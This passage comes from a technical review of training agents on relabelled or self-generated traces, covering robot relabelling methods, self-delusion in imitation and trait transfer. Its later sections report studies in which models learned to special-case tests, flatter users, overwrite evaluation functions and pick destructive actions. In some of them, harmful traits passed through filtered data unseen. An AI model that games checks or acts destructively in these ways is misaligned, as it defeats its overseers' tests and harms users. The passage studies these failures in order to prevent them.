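| IWR | Copies all recorded actions | 70.0 | 79.7 |
| Sirius | Copies all but those just before an intervention | 71.3 | 80.1 |
| CEILing, adapted | Copies actions from successful attempts | 83.3 | 89.3 |
| Exact relabelling | Copies accepted proposals exactly | 79.2 | 54.8 |
| SeRA without relabelling | None, but keeps human actions from mixed chunks | 91.5 | 94.8 |
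| SeRA | Trains on sets around accepted proposals | 94.7 | 97.0 |

Copying the robot's recorded actions usually gave worse results than ignoring them. IWR and Sirius did worse than SDP on all five tasks online and on four of the five offline. In the offline block-pushing test, IWR solved 52.1% of the tasks and SDP 86.5%. The harm from copying may be greater than this comparison suggests, because IWR, Sirius and CEILing also had the human actions from mixed chunks, which SDP discards. The version of SeRA without relabelling shows that those actions help.

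Li and colleagues suggest that copying a robot's recorded actions reinforces the poor ones, which can occur without triggering an intervention or in a successful attempt. Their simulated teacher intervenes only when the robot's action differs from its own by more than a threshold, so smaller errors enter the data as targets. It also checks the robot less often as training progresses.

This seems to contradict the 2020 result, where keeping the robot's actions helped. One likely reason is that the robots were at different stages. Mandlekar and colleagues' robot had already learned from 30 demonstrations and succeeded in 58% of attempts, and its operator added only three rounds of data. In the newer online tests, the data began with a policy trained from scratch and grew over 300 rounds, so it may have contained more clumsy behaviour. SDP is also a stronger starting point than plain cloning,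 which leaves less for the extra data to improve.

Copying may be safer when the attempts are carefully selected. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), a verifier picked out the robot's own good attempts. In several cases, training on them worked at least as well as training on the same number of human demonstrations. This fits the table, where copying only successful attempts did the least harm of the three copying methods.

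Replacing the actions can also produce a policy that rarely succeeds. On an offline task of picking up a can, copying the proposals exactly succeeded 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.8% for SDP. When the researchers kept the sets but removed the agreement check, success on a three-piece assembly task fell from 98.9% to 9.5%. They suspect that the next version of the policy learns a wrong proposal and then proposes it again. The agreement check can't catch such an error once enough versions have learned it.

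More than half of SeRA's average lead over SDP comes from the human actions in mixed chunks. Relabelling adds another 3.2 points online and 2.2 offline. The split was similar when a real robot had to pick two tomatoes from a plant and put them in a bowl, with a person providing the corrections. SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, the version without relabelling in 12 and SDP in 8. IWR did worst and failed all ten trials in which the top tomato was at the back of the plant. Sirius and CEILing did slightly better than SDP this time. With so few trials, the difference between 16 and 12 could easily be chance, so the tomato test is weak evidence about the effect of relabelling by itself.

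The simulations have more trials but a less realistic teacher. It always acts optimally and reacts to single actions, which the people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study did not do. Teegavarapu and colleagues also ranked six learning methods using different simulated teachers. A teacher that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking as real people, while one that reacted to poor single actions produced a less similar ranking. SeRA's lead over the copying methods may therefore differ with real people.

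### Changing the instruction instead of the action

Unlike SeRA, which changes the actions for a given task, *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* keeps the actions and changes the instruction, as AgentHER does, but then uses reinforcement learning instead of cloning. The robot makes several attempts at one instruction, usually eight. If fewer than 80% of them succeed, a video-understanding model takes one of the failures and writes an instruction for what the robot did, or reports that the robot did nothing meaningful. The model then scores every attempt in the group under the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for uncertain cases. GRPO trains the policy on both the original and the new instruction, so the original task still needs a reward.

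This helps most when the robot hardly ever succeeds, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails. In one simulated task, the robot initially never managed to close a microwave, and its success rate stayed at zero with GRPO alone. With new instructions such as "Pull the microwave door open", it reached 60% after 60 training steps and eventually 94%. When a physical robot had to put a green container in a bowl, its success rate rose from zero to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO alone.

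The content of the labels mattered. When the researchers swapped the new instructions between groups of attempts and changed nothing else, success on the microwave task was 0% instead of 94%. In Che and colleagues' test of next-state prediction, by contrast, mismatched data preserved most of the gain. Imitating the relabelled attempts also worked poorly. On another set of simulated tasks, a method that imitated them using a contrastive loss reached 1.5% after 20 steps, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for Learning from Hindsight.

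Relabelling creates a statistical problem, because the robot produced its actions while following the original instruction g, and training now treats them as responses to the new instruction g′. At each step t, the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid o_t, g')}{\pi(a_t \mid o_t, g)}$$

measures how much more likely the action $a_t$ is under the new instruction, given the observation $o_t$. An exact correction multiplies the ratios of all steps up to t, since the earlier actions determine how likely the robot is to get that far. But small differences compound. If every ratio is 0.94, the product after 100 steps is about 0.002, and if every ratio is 1.06, it is about 340. A few attempts then dominate the update, which varies greatly from batch to batch. In the robot data, the median product was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², and the largest tenth of the products carried 68.7% of the total weight.

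Learning from Hindsight uses only the current step's ratio $\rho_t$. This keeps the variance low but introduces a bias, because the ratio doesn't account for how often the robot would reach each situation under the new instruction. For example, a robot told to fetch the green container may only occasionally pick up a roll of tape. Situations with the tape in its gripper are therefore rare in the data, although they would be common if the instruction were to put the tape in the bowl. The bias is small when both instructions lead to similar actions, and the median single-step ratio was 0.94. Accepting the bias seems to be the right choice, since two versions of the exact correction did worse than GRPO without relabelling.

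*Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to Craftax, a game with tasks such as collecting wood and defeating zombies. A language model takes a text version of each trace and generates instructions that the trace might fulfil. The reward is the similarity between the embeddings of each step and the instruction, so training doesn't use the game's rewards. The agent learns with a form of Q-learning, which depends less on the instruction the agent was following.

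The agent averaged a 33.1% success rate on the game's 22 original tasks and completed about ten of them at least some of the time. The comparison agents completed fewer than four, and even the one trained on the game's true rewards did worse overall. The similarity reward is sensitive to its threshold. A low threshold speeds up early learning but can reward half-finished tasks. The method also keeps only ten instructions in its buffer, so the agent can forget tasks that rarely come up. On the instruction "wake up", for instance, Zhang and colleagues found that the agent trained on true rewards did better, succeeding 90.5% of the time.

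## What copied traces pass on besides the intended skill

The similarity reward in Craftax could give an agent a high score for a half-finished task. Getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted is often called *reward hacking*. Cloning, next-state prediction and self-distillation give the agent no task score to raise, so a developer might hope that they avoid the problem.

Training on copied traces removes one cause of reward hacking, since a cloning loss doesn't push the policy toward a trick that appears in none of the traces. But several of the methods above use a judge model to choose which traces to copy, and any trace the judge wrongly approves enters the training data. A policy can also pick up bad habits from traces that pass every check, because the loss usually covers everything the agent wrote and did, including its guesses and the plans it abandoned.

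### Mistaking a guess for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A developer records the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew, over many games in which the prize is in each box half the time. The developer then trains a sequence model on these recordings.

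The model predicts the expert's games accurately. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 until the expert opens one, and then predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

When the model plays the game itself, it has no information, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. But it treats this choice as if the expert had made it and again predicts a prize with certainty, as it would have after picking box 2. The correct probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this error *self-delusion*.

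Even a bad result may not correct the error. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 first and loses. If it treats its own move as the expert's, the weight for machine 3 being the best is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03, and the weight for each other machine is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015. The probability that machine 3 is the best is then 0.03/0.09, or 33%. It started at 20%, so the loss has raised the probability when it should have lowered it to about 8%.

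The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*, which carry no information about the hidden fact because the model chose them without knowing it. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the result, the correct update is

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The mistaken update contains an extra factor, $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty plays with each update. With the mistaken update, the model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. With the correct one, it tried more machines and was mostly playing the best one by the end of every run.

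A neural network has no separate factor that a developer could delete, so the correction has to come from training. For predictions, the model can act and then learn from what happens. If it opens boxes at random, half of them contain a frog, and the prediction loss moves its estimate to 1/2. For actions, an expert who knows the hidden fact has to label the situations the model reaches, as in DAgger. But DAgger's labels matter less as the student gets better at copying the expert, whereas self-delusion persists however much data the developer has. Ortega and colleagues did not settle how to avoid self-delusion with only a fixed set of demonstrations.

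The paper concludes that a model can't learn from its own actions, only from their effects. This is a reason to train an agent to predict the next states in its own traces rather than to clone its actions. The paper also applies the argument to goal-conditioned policies. Requesting a goal is a choice too, but the policy treats the request as information about the world, much as the gambler told to earn 1 acted as if the gamble would pay off.

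Suppose the experts in the hotel booking example knew which date format each site used. A model trained to imitate them types 03/04 for 3 April on a new site, and may then treat its own entry as evidence that the site puts the day first. It would enter the departure date the same way, with more confidence. Seeing "Arrival: 4 March" on the page could correct the mistake, and Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when observations reveal the hidden fact. Their evidence is calculations and short simulations, so it doesn't show how often language agents make this mistake.

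A student that clones the traces of a better-informed teacher may also learn to state things it doesn't know. If the teacher has seen which box holds the prize, the student may learn to name a box without knowing whether it is the right one, much as the Tau-Bench agent learned to write down an account ID it hadn't seen yet. Self-distillation on the student's own attempts reduces this risk, because the teacher can favour a correction after the student guesses wrong.

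But a teacher that already knows the answer has no reason to look it up. If the boxes had windows, the student should look through them first, but the teacher's guidance would favour opening a box immediately. Ortega and colleagues did not test this, but it would help explain why SELF found that an agent got worse when SDPO's teacher also had the correct outcome in its prompt.

### Learning to cheat from honest answers

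The recordings in the two-box game leave out what the expert knew, and a trace can also leave out the instruction that shaped it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested what happens when a model trains on its own good answers under a different prompt from the one that produced them.

They gave GPT-4o mini programming problems along with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to *special-case* the wrong one, which means writing code that returns the expected output for that particular input. The experiment had three steps:

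1. The model answered with a system prompt telling it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It did so in 28% of its answers.
2. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones, and a judge model removed any remaining hacks. They also checked the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained the model on these examples, either with the original system prompt or without it.

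Training with the original prompt made the model special-case less often on new problems of the same kind. Training without it made the model special-case significantly more often than before, although every answer in the data was honest. The increase was almost as large as when a model was trained on only hacks with the original prompt. That comparison isn't quite fair, since keeping the prompt may have taught the model trained on hacks to cheat mainly when told to.

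The likely cause is the model's reasoning before its answers. In about half of the examples, the model mentioned the test cases. In 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, where the task is to return the largest of three numbers, the model reasons that it may sometimes have to return the first number to satisfy a test, then writes an ordinary maximum function. Without the system prompt, this example shows a model considering a hack that nobody suggested.

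Training on the answers without the reasoning would test this explanation, but Azarbal and colleagues didn't do that. When they trained other models on the same data, special-casing increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had often special-cased before the training. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more special-casing than keeping it. Azarbal and colleagues don't think this effect explains why leading models game rewards today, but it shows that a tendency to cheat can get through an almost perfect filter on outcomes.

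Relabelling also pairs a trace with an instruction that didn't produce it. When AgentHER removes the Michelin star from the restaurant request, the agent's text stays the same. If the agent had written that it would ignore the star because no restaurant had one, the training example would show it dropping a requirement while appearing to fulfil the whole request. The example should still pass a judge's check that the trace fulfils the new request. Ding measured task success and label validity, and neither would reveal whether the trained agent had learned to drop requirements.

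The risk depends on what the developer copies. NNetNav has the model choose every action again given the new instruction, which should remove much of the reasoning that belonged to the old situation. GCSL copies no written reasoning, but it has a simple version of the same problem, because its averaging step brings habits from one goal into the policy for another.

### Changing the prompt on purpose

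If removing a bad instruction can spread bad behaviour, adding one during training might contain it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this with data that did contain bad behaviour, training Qwen2-7B on programming solutions that all hard-coded the expected output. In the inoculated version, they added a request to each training prompt for code that works only on the given test case. They then tested the model without this request.

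The inoculated models cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems than it had before training, apparently because it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. The idea is that training is less likely to make cheating the default if the prompt already explains the cheating.

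The prompt's wording can matter a lot. In a test on agreeing with users' wrong answers to maths problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. In four of five cases, prompts that drew out more bad behaviour before training tended to protect better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the Qwen base model didn't follow the requests to cheat, so the researchers couldn't use this rule to choose a prompt.

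Inoculation may also hide a behaviour instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The prompt had looked like an effective remedy under standard evaluation, but the model still gave harmful answers under other system prompts, including a benign one.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a follow-up to the perfect-labels experiment, reverses the original swap. The model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and is then trained on those answers as if the prompt had permitted it. This prevented models from learning to special-case code, overwrite evaluation functions and flatter users. In one setting with a strong monitor, however, it led to lower performance on the true objective than standard training.

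These results suggest both a benefit and a risk in relabelling agent traces. The original instruction was usually stricter than the new one, which resembles the helpful swap. But AgentHER uses only runs in which the agent failed to meet the original instruction, so the traces may contain the shortcuts that instruction was meant to prevent.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A reader could have found the problem in the perfect-labels data because the reasoning mentioned tests. But in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the data appear unrelated to what the model learns from them.

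*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the main experiment of Cloud and colleagues. A teacher model receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student, which starts as the same model without the prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. It then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in GPT-4o, models of the GPT-4.1 family and a Qwen model. They also found that harmful tendencies could pass to a student through numbers, code and written reasoning.

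A small image classifier shows the effect more simply. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran this experiment 100 times. The student classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance, although it had never trained on a digit or a label.

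Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains why this can happen. Let $\Delta_T$ be a small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on some input with respect to its weights. The student still has the original weights, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step of size α to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

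$$\Delta_S = \alpha J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \alpha\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0.$$

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. If $\Delta_T$ was a gradient step on some task, then to a first approximation, a small enough student step can't make the student worse at that task.

In a toy example, a network has only two weights. Its liking for cats depends on the first weight, and its number output is the sum of both. Training the teacher to like cats raises the first weight by 1, so its number output also rises by 1. The student starts with the teacher's original weights and trains only on the number output, which would be the same whichever weight had changed. A gradient step of size 0.5 raises both of the student's weights by 0.5. The student now matches the teacher's number exactly and has acquired half of the teacher's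 increased liking for cats.

The theorem covers only one small step from shared starting weights. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change. In the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora found that 78% of the student's steps pointed in a direction that helped with digits, but the alignment was tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed even this small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

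Shared starting weights make a large difference in language models too, but they aren't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on number sequences and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, and among those that passed, the animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of training data both differed, 19% passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

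Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA), and that it depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer in three larger models when all weights were trained. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all weights, though only in a model with 160 million parameters.

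### Tests with agents

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), Dang, Xie and Younis tested whether an agent's traces can pass on a dangerous habit. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to choose destructive actions, such as deleting a file or terminating an account. This model then wrote short plans for safe tasks, such as recording test results in a log. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a word related to deletion or named a destructive tool, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest.

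They tested the student on ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, where it could either destroy something or choose a reversible action. One control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. Another learned from a teacher trained on the same tasks as the destructive one, but with reversible actions. The first column of results comes from plans that nobody executed, and the other two from a simulation that carried out each action. All figures are percentages:

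| Model | Destructive first choice, plan only | Destructive first choice, executed | Runs that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Control, random tasks | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Control, reversible actions | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

The controls show that part of the effect in the first column did not come from the teacher's bias. Training on short plans taught the students to act immediately, sometimes destructively. When the agents could investigate before acting, both control students made destructive first choices about as rarely as the original model, but the biased student still made them in a quarter of runs.

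The size of the effect is uncertain, because three training runs gave destructive rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% on the plan-only test. On the more realistic TerminalBench, the student showed a related bias in only 2 of 26 cases, which could be chance. Students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything. A judge model searched the filtered plans for destructive intent but removed only 1 of 1,200, and students still picked up the habit.

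Dang and colleagues couldn't find what passed on the teacher's destructive habit. The filter may have contributed. It removed 39% to 84% of the destructive teacher's plans and almost none of the controls', so the selection of remaining tasks could contain a pattern that isn't visible in any single plan. Larger models inherited the habit even when the filter kept most of the data, so heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation.

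The student in this experiment learned from another model that the researchers had deliberately biased. When an agent instead clones traces from its current weights under the same prompt, teacher and student are identical, so $\Delta_T$ is zero and the theorem predicts no transfer, which agrees with the date-field calculation. In AgentHER's first round, a Qwen model learned from GPT-3.5's traces. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that hidden traits would pass only weakly between such different models.

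Self-distillation deserves more caution. The teacher in SELF has nearly the same weights as the student but different information in its prompt, and the cat-loving teacher also differed from its student only in its prompt. A teacher can also pass on traits without writing the training text. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, 2026) trained a Llama model on its own answers to harmless prompts, with a misaligned teacher that only scored the words. The share of harmful answers on their tests rose from 6.7% to 67.2%, compared with 57.6% when the student copied the teacher's filtered answers. In a similar test with a Qwen model, removing the student's own harmful answers before each update made no difference.

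A user's reply in the teacher's prompt might therefore change more than the behaviour the user comments on. For instance, praise for a flattering answer could make the teacher's tone more flattering in general, and the student could learn that tone from answers that contain no obvious flattery. This is an inference from the two experiments, which influenced the teacher in different ways from SELF. Nief and colleagues used a prompt that described a personality, and Askin and colleagues used a teacher with altered weights, whereas SELF's teacher receives ordinary feedback from the environment.
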